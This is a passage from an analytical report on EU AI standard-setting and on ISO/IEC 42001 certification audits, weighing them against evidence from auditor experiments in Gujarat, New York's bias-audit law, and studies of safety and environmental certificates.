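The Commission's review is weakest, though, on the questions that worry the critics. The Commission says that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the text follows the proper procedure and complies with the law. It could reject a fairness test that measured the wrong thing, but if the committee chose a threshold of 80% and a critic wanted 90%, the Act would contain no figure to compare them with. A refusal would also cause another delay. The Act allows the Commission to write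 its own "common specifications", but the Commission said in its reply that it had no plans to do so unless the finished standards proved inadequate.

### Who sits in JTC 21

The remaining defence is that civil society takes part in the drafting, but its role is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group critical of corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The Commission, which depends on JTC 21's work, replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the committee's experts.

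The Commission's figure comes from a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. A trade union representative chairs the group, so it has little obvious reason to favour industry, although it may want to show that its efforts are working. The Commission doesn't give the number of respondents or a breakdown, and the results are on a platform that outsiders can't access. The category of "independents" is also loose. It might include a self-employed consultant who works mainly for one technology company, which may be why the campaigners want consultants to name their clients.

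Even an accurate count of members would not show who has influence. One company might pay an engineer to attend every meeting and rewrite clauses between meetings, while five academics read the drafts when they have time. It could then be true both that academics outnumber industry on the membership list and that industry has more influence over the text.

Some outside groups hold important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group that produced EN 18286. ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in all the working groups and, according to CEN-CENELEC, contributed to that standard from the beginning. The trade unions, 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit take part in technical discussions, while the environmental group ECOS mostly observes.

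The EU also helps fund participation in standards work. In an average year it gives ANEC €1.37 million, ECOS €833,000 and the trade union confederation €366,000 in operating grants, plus €1.65 million to Small Business Standards for specific activities. This money has to cover standards of every kind, from household appliances to construction products. The Commission concedes that these organisations still struggle with the length of the processes, the cost of taking part and the way the standards bodies are run.

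It also defends industry's large role on the grounds that companies have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. Both points are true, and philosophers would probably write a poor standard on cybersecurity. But the wording of a standard affects job applicants screened out by a CV tool at least as much as it affects companies, even though the applicants never use the standard.

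### What the public may see

Confidentiality rules make it hard to settle the argument about membership. The European Commission (2025) told the campaigners that data protection and copyright prevent the public from seeing the list of members and the minutes, and suggested that the campaigners join a national standards body. Even the platform where members work lists only the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer. A code of conduct bars participants from revealing who else attended without consent.

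Other standards bodies are more open. IEEE, for example, names the working group members and balloters in IEEE 7000, and it still finds volunteers.

The campaigners proposed that JTC 21 adopt the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that those experts have to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good reason not to copy all the rules, but it doesn't justify hiding affiliations, since a company's engineer could declare her employer and continue drafting. On disclosure, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC.

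In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish dispute about rock fill that had damaged a building, the EU's Court of Justice treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law and stressed that the Commission has to monitor the standards bodies' work in detail. In January 2025, however, the Commission told campaigners that it was not responsible for what those bodies produce or how they produce it. The Ombudsman found this hard to reconcile with the case law, and the Commission then acknowledged that it had a "central role" before, during and after the drafting.

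The other case began when two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused. On 5 March 2024 the Court ruled against it, because such standards form part of EU law and there is an overriding public interest in letting people read the law. Publishers can normally charge for a standard, but since October 2026 anyone has had a strong claim to see EN 18286 on request.

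A standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal refers to it, so in the Commission's view the ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. The Commission also holds that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This narrow reading is legally plausible, but it means that people who didn't take part in the public enquiry gain the right to read the text only when it is too late to change it.

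The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied with the written answers. In a further letter, she asked for a meeting before mid-June 2026 on whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies. In her decision, which followed on 25 November, she found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that its review of the finished texts was meaningful, and that it was working to involve more of civil society.

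The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to use whatever means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, her office announced the decision under the title *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which mentions the request but not that she had cleared the Commission. She can't compel the Commission to follow her suggestions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules. If a later standard sets the threshold for recruitment tools at 80%, a rejected applicant will be able to read the number but may never find out who argued for 90%.

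## What an auditor can and cannot establish

Most makers of high-risk AI in the EU will assess their own systems, with no outside review required before sale. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at least requires a visit from an outside auditor. What the auditor can find depends on the length of the visit and on what the company shows. What buyers learn also depends on whether the auditor can afford to risk losing a client by reporting problems.

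### From application to certificate

ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the general rules for such audits, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds the rules for AI. NABCB, India's accreditation board, lists both clause by clause in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form on which certification bodies must show how they meet each rule.

Suppose the company with the CV-ranking tool applies for certification. It tells the certification body which activities it wants to cover, which work it outsources and whether a consultant helped build its management system. The certification body must make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The scope therefore has to include the people who prepare the tool's training data, though the company can leave out the chatbot on its website.

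In stage 1, the auditors mainly read documents, such as the AI policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability. Sigman (2025), whose employer Schellman does these audits, writes in *ISO 42001* that this usually takes a day or two. The auditors might notice that the company wrote its impact assessment before it retrained the tool. They have to point out anything that could become a nonconformity later, and the company gets time to fix it.

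In stage 2, the auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch them work and go through records, which according to Sigman takes one to three weeks. Under ISO/IEC 42006, they also have to determine whether the company has achieved its own AI objectives. For the fairness objective, they have to compare the latest result, a shortlisting rate for women at 84% of the men's, with the company's threshold of 80%. They don't have to determine whether 84% would satisfy a court, because the audit is expressly "not a legal compliance audit".

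If the auditors find one release that nobody tested for fairness, they will probably record a minor nonconformity. The company can still get its certificate once the certification body accepts its plan to correct the problem. If nobody has ever run the test, the nonconformity will probably be major, and the company must correct it before it can get the certificate. If the certification body can't verify the correction within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. The auditors must describe their evidence in detail but may not suggest a cause or a solution, because they would then be auditing their own advice.

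Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate. This helps guard against an auditor who has become too friendly with the client, but the decision-maker works for the same certification body and relies largely on the audit team's report.

The certificate lasts three years. The certification body must carry out a surveillance audit within twelve months of the certification decision, another in the following year, and a full audit before renewal. Each surveillance audit covers complaints, changes, internal audits and earlier nonconformities, but only a sample of the controls in Annex A. The certification body normally agrees the dates with the company in advance, but it can arrive unannounced to investigate a complaint. It must suspend the certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, and withdraw it or reduce its scope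 if the company doesn't resolve the problem in time.

### How much the auditors have time to see

ISO/IEC 42006 has a binding annex on audit time. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from an audit firm, gives figures that it attributes to the standard. They depend on how many people work on AI and on whether the company builds AI or only uses it. These are some of the figures, in auditor days:

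| People working on AI | Builds AI | Only uses AI | Has several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

If half of the CV company's sixty employees work on the tool or support those who do, the starting figure is 8.5 days. Ireland's standards body, NSAI, tells its clients that certification bodies then adjust this figure by a percentage for factors such as sensitive uses and complicated systems. With an invented increase of 20% for recruitment, the initial audit takes 10.2 days. A surveillance audit takes a third of the initial time, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, so two of them add 6.8 days. The auditors therefore spend 17 days on the company before its certificate comes up for renewal, which is less than two weeks of work for two auditors.

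Audit time grows much more slowly than the number of people working on AI. A firm with 175 such people gets 13 days and a firm with ten gets 5, so auditors see a far smaller share of the work at the larger firm.

Auditors have to rely on samples. Suppose the CV company released fifty versions in a year and skipped the fairness test for one of them. An auditor who picks five releases at random has a 10% chance of finding it. If the company skipped the test ten times, the chance of finding at least one of those releases rises to 69%. An audit is therefore quite good at finding repeated failures but poor at finding a single one, even though one untested release could affect thousands of applicants. The auditors have to tell the company, both at the closing meeting and in the audit report, that their evidence came from a sample. But the report is confidential unless the company agrees to share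 it, so a buyer may never see the warning.

Records can also be wrong. A stored report of 84% shows only that somebody recorded that figure. An auditor learns a lot more by picking a release and watching an engineer run the test on it. The rules allow this, because they list observation as a method, but they don't require it for any particular test.

### Who may audit AI

An auditor of AI management systems needs education equivalent to a university degree and at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection. At least one year of work must relate to AI systems. The auditor also needs at least 24 hours of training that covers auditing AI management systems. They must have recently completed at least ten audit days or three audits of management systems, which may have been for quality or information security.

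These are modest demands. Someone with one year of AI experience can check whether a company tested its model, but may not notice that the test was badly designed. At the CV company, such an auditor might not ask how the company decided that the men and women in its test were "similarly qualified". ISO/IEC 42006 partly compensates by requiring the audit team as a whole to know about bias, data quality, impact assessment and machine learning. A technical expert can also advise the auditors. The team must know the codes of conduct and good practice for trustworthy AI in the client's industry, but nobody on it needs the training in moral philosophy that a Value Lead is expected to have under IEEE 7000.

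Experienced auditors were scarce when the standard came out. An audit team leader is supposed to have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years after the year of publication, three information security audits are enough. A company certified in 2026 may therefore have been audited by a team whose leader had never taken part in an AI audit.

ISO/IEC 42006 is much stricter about conflicts of interest. A certification body may not advise the companies it certifies on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or do their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". It may teach public courses if it gives only generic information, and it may assess whether a client is ready for the audit. These rules would prohibit AIUC's practice of helping the companies it certifies.

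### When a company withholds code or data

Before the audit, the certification body has to ask the company whether it will withhold anything confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. The certification body then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that information. If it can't, it must tell the company that the audit can't go ahead until they agree on access.

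Auditors of a management system often don't need to see the source code. They can learn without reading the CV company's software that it tests each release. Raw data matter more. If the company refuses to show the 2,000 CVs from its fairness test because they contain personal information, the auditors can't check whether the test left out applicants with career breaks, the group affected by the original problem. A sensible compromise would be to let the auditors look at a random selection of the CVs, with names removed, on the company's premises.

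The certification body decides for itself whether it can do the audit without the information a company withholds, and it loses a fee if it calls the audit off. Certificates don't have to mention withheld information. Two companies could therefore hold certificates with the same wording even if one gave the auditor all its files and the other withheld its data.

### Why the certificate is not a label

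ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The certificate must also give the version of the statement of applicability that the auditors used, so a buyer can at least ask the company for the right document.

The ban exists because the auditors may have looked closely at only a few of the company's releases. A badge next to the tool's "rank applicants" button would lead a recruiter to think someone had tested the ranking. The older rule against putting such marks on packaging is easy to apply to a box of screws, but software usually has no box, and a company can quickly add a badge to its login screen.

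The company may still tell people about its certificate, but a statement that accompanies the product has to name the company, the standard and the certification body, and must not imply that the product is certified. The company could write "Our AI management system is certified to ISO/IEC 42001 by" followed by the certifier's name, but not "certified fair AI". The certification body is supposed to act against misleading claims, if necessary by withdrawing the certificate. A company that wants a mark on the product itself needs a product certification scheme, which may take the management system certificate into account to avoid duplicate tests.

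### Auditors paid by the audited: the Gujarat experiment

A company seeking an ISO certificate chooses and pays its certification body. The best evidence on how such an arrangement affects auditors comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment conducted with the environmental regulator of the state of Gujarat.

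From 1996, Gujarat required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their emissions and sent a report to the regulator. Its rules were in some ways stricter than ISO's. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike them off for false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

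The sample consisted of 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
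- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and typically ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made these "back-checks" at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements at the same plants.

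| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | About 29% | About 5% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors apparently made up numbers that were good enough to pass without looking suspicious.

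Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported differently depending on who had hired them, so the reform didn't work simply by attracting more honest auditors. The improvement was large but incomplete, since the auditors' readings still clustered below the limit more than the back-check readings did.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely high readings in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

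Honest audits changed the behaviour of the plants at risk of serious penalties, which makes sense given how the regulator behaved. It seldom closed a plant that was slightly over the limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed, but they do have two hints. The readings auditors reported jumped when the bonus for accuracy began. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant under the old system also became more accurate at other plants under that system, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

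### Which of these reforms ISO certification has

| Reform in Gujarat | Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| Someone else picks the auditor | The company picks the certification body and can object to individual auditors |
| A central fund pays a fixed fee | The company pays a fee it has agreed with the certification body |
| The fee covers the cost of proper work | The rules fix the audit time but not the price |
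| Outsiders repeat a random sample of the work | Accreditation bodies review procedures and watch some audits |
| Auditors earn more for accuracy | No bonus, but a certification body can lose its accreditation |

The rule on audit time is the closest match. It prevents a certification body from undercutting its rivals by offering a two-day audit, as auditors in Gujarat in effect did. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires certification bodies to have insurance or an equivalent for harm caused by their own failures during certification, with cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. That gives an insurer a reason to ask how careful they are.

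The other reforms are missing, and the ban on consulting doesn't replace them. The ban removes one source of income that could tempt a certification body to be lenient, but the body still earns certification fees. If it fails too many clients, it will lose business to more lenient competitors.

Outright fabrication may be less common here than in Gujarat. Large certification bodies such as BSI and DNV have international reputations, and a scandal over one AI company could lose them business in every other field. Duflo and colleagues agree that reputation can make auditors more careful where a few large firms dominate, but add that in the United States reports were still unreliable without public oversight. The audits also differ in that a dishonest auditor in Gujarat had to fake a number, whereas one here would mostly have to fake a judgement that a procedure is adequate. An auditor can be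 generous with such a judgement without lying, which makes leniency more tempting and harder to prove.

### Bias audits in New York

New York City has tried compulsory audits of AI itself. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

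Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. If the CV company's original tool shortlisted 20% of men and 15% of women, the published ratio would be 0.75, and the law would still let employers use the tool, although they might break other laws against discrimination. Requiring publication without a pass mark resembles the "ethical disclosure" that Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt recommend for European standards.

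*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. It is impossible to tell how many of the employers without a report broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a report may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be ignoring it.

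Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. The tools may be that good, but an employer that got a bad result could also stop using the tool, or reconsider whether the law covered it, without publishing the result. Back-checks could settle such a question in Gujarat, but nobody in New York routinely repeats the calculations.

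Enforcement has been weak since then. New York State's Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Few complaints are to be expected, because applicants who don't know that a tool rejected them have no reason to complain about a missing audit.

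### A certified factory in Karachi

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. Workers died behind barred windows and locked exits. Weeks earlier, the factory had obtained a certificate under SA8000, a standard for decent working conditions that includes health and safety.

The Italian certification body RINA had issued the certificate based on a local subcontractor's audit. RINA denied responsibility. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but that doesn't explain why so many people couldn't get out.

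An auditor who finds a door unlocked learns little about the rest of the year, because managers can unlock it for the day of the audit. Bars on windows are easier to catch, because nobody takes them down for a visit. AI companies have equivalents of both. An auditor may see a human reviewer carefully checking the CV tool's rankings and not know that she usually approves two hundred an hour. But any competent auditor should notice if the software has no button for overruling the ranking.

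ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certification bodies from outsourcing ISO/IEC 42001 audits to another organisation, though they may still hire individual outside auditors. This would rule out an arrangement like RINA's in Karachi. The Karachi case can't show how often certificates are this wrong, since people know about it only because of the fire. Other factories may have had the same locked doors and kept their certificates because they never had a fire.

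### The allegations against Delve

A more recent dispute concerns Delve, an American start-up whose software prepares companies for the audits behind ISO 27001 certificates for information security and SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm assesses a company's security controls. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve of faking evidence. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions for them and that the audit firms "rubber stamp" the reports.

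The accusation against Delve rests partly on a leaked spreadsheet with links to customers' draft reports. According to ComplianceHub.wiki, the accuser analysed 493 or 494 leaked SOC 2 reports and found them essentially identical. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports Delve's reply that it doesn't issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates.

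Templates could explain a lot of identical wording, and drafts are not finished reports. But templates would not explain identical test results from companies with different systems, if the drafts contain them. These were still allegations, which Delve denied, when IANS Research summarised the dispute on 30 March 2026. The case is relevant to AI certificates because companies buy similar help to prepare for ISO/IEC 42001. If one supplier writes the policies, collects the evidence and recommends the auditor, the adviser and auditor may be only formally separate.

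### Who catches a bad auditor

Defenders of certification reply that auditors work under supervision. An accreditation body examines a certification body's procedures and staff competence, and watches its auditors at work during a client's audit. Sigman reports that the accreditation body does this every year. Certification bodies must also occasionally observe their own auditors on site, investigate complaints and, at each surveillance audit, follow up earlier nonconformities.

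These checks should catch unqualified auditors, missing procedures and undisguised conflicts of interest, but they are less likely to catch leniency. On NABCB's form, the certification body lists the document that addresses each requirement, and assessors mark whether it complies, so they are checking written procedures for checking other documents. Watching an audit is better, but auditors who know they are being watched will probably be more careful than usual. RINA was accredited for SA8000 when it certified the factory in Karachi, and the regulator had approved all the auditors in Gujarat.

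Accreditation also doesn't cover certificates from certifiers that never sought it. Sigman recalls that one organisation claimed to be the first certified to ISO/IEC 42001 before the final draft was out. Buyers can guard against such certificates fairly easily by asking who accredited the certifier.

The Gujarat results support a different kind of supervision, in which a second team repeats some of the audits without warning. For ISO/IEC 42001, an accreditation body could send a second team to a random fifth of certified companies a few weeks after the first audit and compare the nonconformities each team found. Two honest teams would sometimes disagree, but a certification body whose auditors regularly missed what the second team found would have to explain why. For companies the size of the CV firm, repeating a fifth of the 10.2-day initial audits would add about two auditor days per company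 on average. The accreditation body would have to choose the second team, and a common fund would have to pay for it. Otherwise, the second team would have the same reason to be lenient as the first.

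## Whether certified organisations perform better: evidence from older standards

An audit that misses a lot can still be worth having if certified organisations do better than uncertified ones. Researchers have studied this for decades, looking at certificates in workplace safety, environmental management, quality, online privacy and information security. Their results differ, partly because it is hard to distinguish what a certificate changed from what was already there.

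### Three explanations for the same gap

If certified factories report fewer injuries than uncertified ones, certification may have made them safer, which would be a causal effect. Safe factories may also be more likely to apply because they have less to fix before the audit, which would be a selection effect. Or the two groups may count injuries differently. A factory's reported injuries will rise if it starts recording every cut finger, and it may underreport them if it pays a bonus for accident-free months.

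Even if certified factories are safer only because safer factories are more likely to get certified, a buyer can still use the certificate to find a safe supplier. But a government can't rely on that difference to justify making certification compulsory, because a certificate that every factory must have no longer identifies the safe ones.

The most reliable test would be to choose at random which factories get certified, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors. But companies choose whether to apply, so researchers usually combine two other methods. In matching, they pair each certified factory with an uncertified one of similar size, industry and injury history, often using a propensity score, the estimated probability that a factory with those characteristics would get certified. In difference-in-differences, they compare how much each group changed over time.

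These invented figures are injuries per 1,000 workers per year:

| | Before certification | After certification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified factories | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| All uncertified factories | 14 | 13 | −1 |
| Matched uncertified factories | 11 | 9 | −2 |

Injuries fell by 3, to 7, in the certified factories and by 2, to 13, in their matched counterparts, which may have improved because the whole industry bought better machines. The estimated effect of certification is the difference between these declines, 3 − 2 = 1. Without certification, the certified factories would have had about 8 injuries instead of 7, so certification reduced injuries by an eighth. Comparing only the years after certification would suggest that certificates nearly halve injuries, but the certified factories were already safer before certification.

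This calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without certification. If the certified factories had also hired better safety managers that year, the estimate would include the managers' effect as well as the certificate's. The calculation also can't correct for a change in record-keeping. If injuries fell from 10 to 7, but the factory went from recording 70% of them to recording all of them, the figures would show 7 in both years and no effect.

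### Injuries in American workplaces

The best-studied safety standard is OHSAS 18001, the predecessor of ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it requires an organisation to have certain processes but doesn't set a limit on bad outcomes. For a long time, there was little good research on safety management systems. In a 2007 systematic review, Robson and colleagues found 13 original studies, only one of high quality, and concluded that the evidence was insufficient to recommend for or against such systems.

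The most favourable of the larger recent studies is *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024). The team linked confidential certification records for 1995 to 2016, from some of the world's largest certification bodies, to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury data for individual workplaces, then used matching and difference-in-differences. The sample included roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* (2022), in which Toffel explains that the team matched each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one and compared their records over several years before and after certification.

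Certification reduced the total number of injury and illness cases by an estimated 20%. Cases in which the worker had to change jobs or do restricted work fell by 24%.

Viswanathan and colleagues also found a selection effect, because workplaces that sought certification already had fewer cases than comparable ones. Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022), a certifier's summary of the working paper, reports that each additional case was associated with a 21% lower probability that a workplace would adopt the standard in the next two years. For cases serious enough to keep someone off work, the figure was 36%. So a buyer who picks a certified supplier benefits from both the supplier's better starting point and its later improvement.

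The 20% figure could be wrong mainly because of differences between firms that the matching couldn't capture. A new plant manager who cares about safety might apply for a certificate and also replace the worst machines, which she would have replaced without the certificate. The injury data also come from employers, so the estimate is too low if certified firms began to record injuries more carefully, and too high if their managers discouraged workers from reporting them. All these workplaces also volunteered, and a company forced to get certified might do the minimum and improve less.

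Certifiers supplied the study's records and have used its result in their marketing. Bureau Veritas writes that the study "eliminates all doubt", but no study of organisations that volunteered for certification can do that. It is still good evidence that a standard prescribing only processes can reduce real harm.

A smaller American study had similar results. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance*, followed 211 listed manufacturers and found that safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability were all better after certification than expected. They measured safety by violations of safety rules, not injuries.

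### No further improvement in Denmark

The American result is hard to reconcile with a larger study from Denmark. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, used national registers to compare 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 similar uncertified ones between 2010 and 2018. The risk of a severe accident was already 14% lower at the certified workplaces two years before they got their certificates, and only 15% lower three years after. Reportable accidents as a whole did not decrease.

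Taken at face value, these results mean that the certificate identified safer workplaces but didn't make them safer. Dyreborg and colleagues mention the possibility that companies improved while preparing for certification. Fitting guards and training supervisors takes time, and a company that wants to pass will do much of it before the audit. But two years is a long time to prepare, and it would be surprising if nearly all the benefit came that early.

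The Danish estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the later comparison runs from 3% to 25% lower risk, so the comparison could have missed a further improvement of perhaps a tenth. It would probably have detected an improvement as large as the American one.

Danish law may explain some of the difference, because it already requires every workplace to assess its risks. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters* (Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues, 2022) found that certified and uncertified Danish workplaces did so about equally often. A certificate adds less where the law already requires much of what the standard does. Denmark also exempted certified workplaces from labour inspectorate visits. If inspections prevent accidents, losing them could have offset some of the benefit of the audits.

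### Dangerous industries certify more

In Spain, selection seems to have worked partly in the opposite direction. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a national survey in which interviewers asked managers at 5,147 companies about certification and accidents. Certificates were more common in industries with more accidents, such as construction and metalworking. Companies in these industries may be under more pressure to show that they take safety seriously.

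| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, with time off work | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

In these raw figures, only the difference in fatal accidents is statistically significant, and certified companies had the higher rate. This difference is also the least reliable, because deaths are rare and the figures average the rates of individual companies. One death in a company with five employees counts as a rate of 200 per 1,000 employees, so a few deaths in tiny firms could explain the whole difference. Once the researchers took industry and size into account, certified companies had significantly fewer minor accidents.

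Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues conclude that certification is "only loosely related" to safety, partly because certification, industry and size together explained less than 5% of the variation in minor accidents. That low percentage mostly reflects how hard it is to predict accidents at a single company. The average difference in minor accidents between certified and uncertified companies, about 13%, would still matter if it were real.

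A more serious problem is that 37% of the companies in the sample counted as certified, when Lo and colleagues report only 56,251 OHSAS 18001 certificates worldwide in 2009, around the time of the survey. The survey deliberately included many large companies, and the interviewers checked some answers against other data, but it seems likely that some managers claimed certificates they didn't have.

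### How often procedures replace prevention

Critics of certification expect decoupling, in which a company has excellent procedures on paper but does little about actual dangers. Madsen and colleagues measured how common this is. They surveyed managers' and employees' representatives at 630 certified and 1,917 uncertified Danish workplaces, and scored each workplace from 0 to 100 on both procedures and prevention. Procedures included whether management considered safety in its other decisions, and prevention included safety instructions and measures against chemical hazards or bullying.

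Certified workplaces averaged higher scores than uncertified ones on both procedures (72 against 63) and prevention (64 against 56). The researchers then divided each scale into low and high, counting a score as low if it would fall in the bottom 40% of uncertified workplaces.

| | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| High on procedures and prevention | 69.2% | 44.8% |
| High on procedures, low on prevention | 14.8% | 15.3% |
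| Low on procedures, high on prevention | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| Low on both | 6.5% | 24.7% |

About one workplace in seven, certified or not, therefore fits the critics' description. Among workplaces with good procedures, 18% of the certified ones were weak on prevention, compared with 25% of the others. Certificates don't seem to cause this kind of decoupling, but they don't eliminate it.

The 6.5% of workplaces that scored low on both scales are more embarrassing for the auditors. They had valid certificates but did worse than most uncertified workplaces on procedures, which auditors are supposed to check.

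The scores are self-reported, and someone who has just been through an audit may give the answers an auditor would like. When the two representatives disagreed on a yes-or-no question, the researchers counted the answer as yes. The survey covers a single period, so it can't show whether the certified workplaces were already better before they applied for certification.

### Pollution and the law

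ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is a harder test because pollution mostly harms people outside the company. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash examined 3,709 American facilities subject to clean air rules, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as breaking the rules. This is a better measure than a survey answer because the facility doesn't grade itself.

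To correct for selection, they estimated how likely each facility was to join, based on factors such as its size, emissions, past violations and inspections, and adjusted the comparison accordingly. Certified facilities spent 7.7 percentage points less time in violation than they would have without the certificate, or nearly two months over the two years. This effect is large, since the average facility was in violation for a little under three months, but it is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about a week to three and a half months.

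The correction assumes that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to join. Potoski and Prakash argue that clean air rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting, not amounts of pollution. But a facility with higher emissions may also have more equipment that can break down. The timing is also a weakness, because some facilities may have got their certificates late in 2001, after most of the months in which the researchers counted violations.

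A facility can obey the law and still pollute a lot. A companion study, *Covenants with weak swords*, compared emissions at more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones reduced them more than others did. But Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, list at least four studies that found no relationship between the standard and environmental performance. They suspect that results vary because heavily polluting facilities may get certified to ease public pressure and avoid inspections, in which case certification would do little to reduce pollution.

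The quality of implementation explains some of the disagreement. Facilities that had implemented ISO 14001 thoroughly had better environmental performance than uncertified ones. Those that had implemented it poorly did no better than uncertified facilities, and neither did certified facilities as a whole. Both kinds of certified facility hold the same certificate, so people living nearby can't use it to tell them apart.

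### What a quality certificate does for workers

ISO 9001 concerns the quality of products, so any effect on workers' safety would be a by-product. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted the standard with similar ones that didn't. They matched companies partly on past injury costs, which helps to rule out that the adopters were safer from the start.

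The adopters were far less likely than the comparison companies to go out of business. Among the survivors, the adopters also had faster growth in sales, employment and average pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs didn't. They may have prevented mainly injuries that cost little, or the small fall may have been due to chance or different record-keeping.

This is roughly what one would expect from a management system aimed at something other than safety. A factory that writes down how to do each job may remove a few hazards along the way, but it won't look for the rest. Similarly, an AI company may have a well-run management system, aimed at reliability and customer satisfaction, that only slightly benefits the people its AI is used to assess.

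### The privacy seal that attracted worse websites

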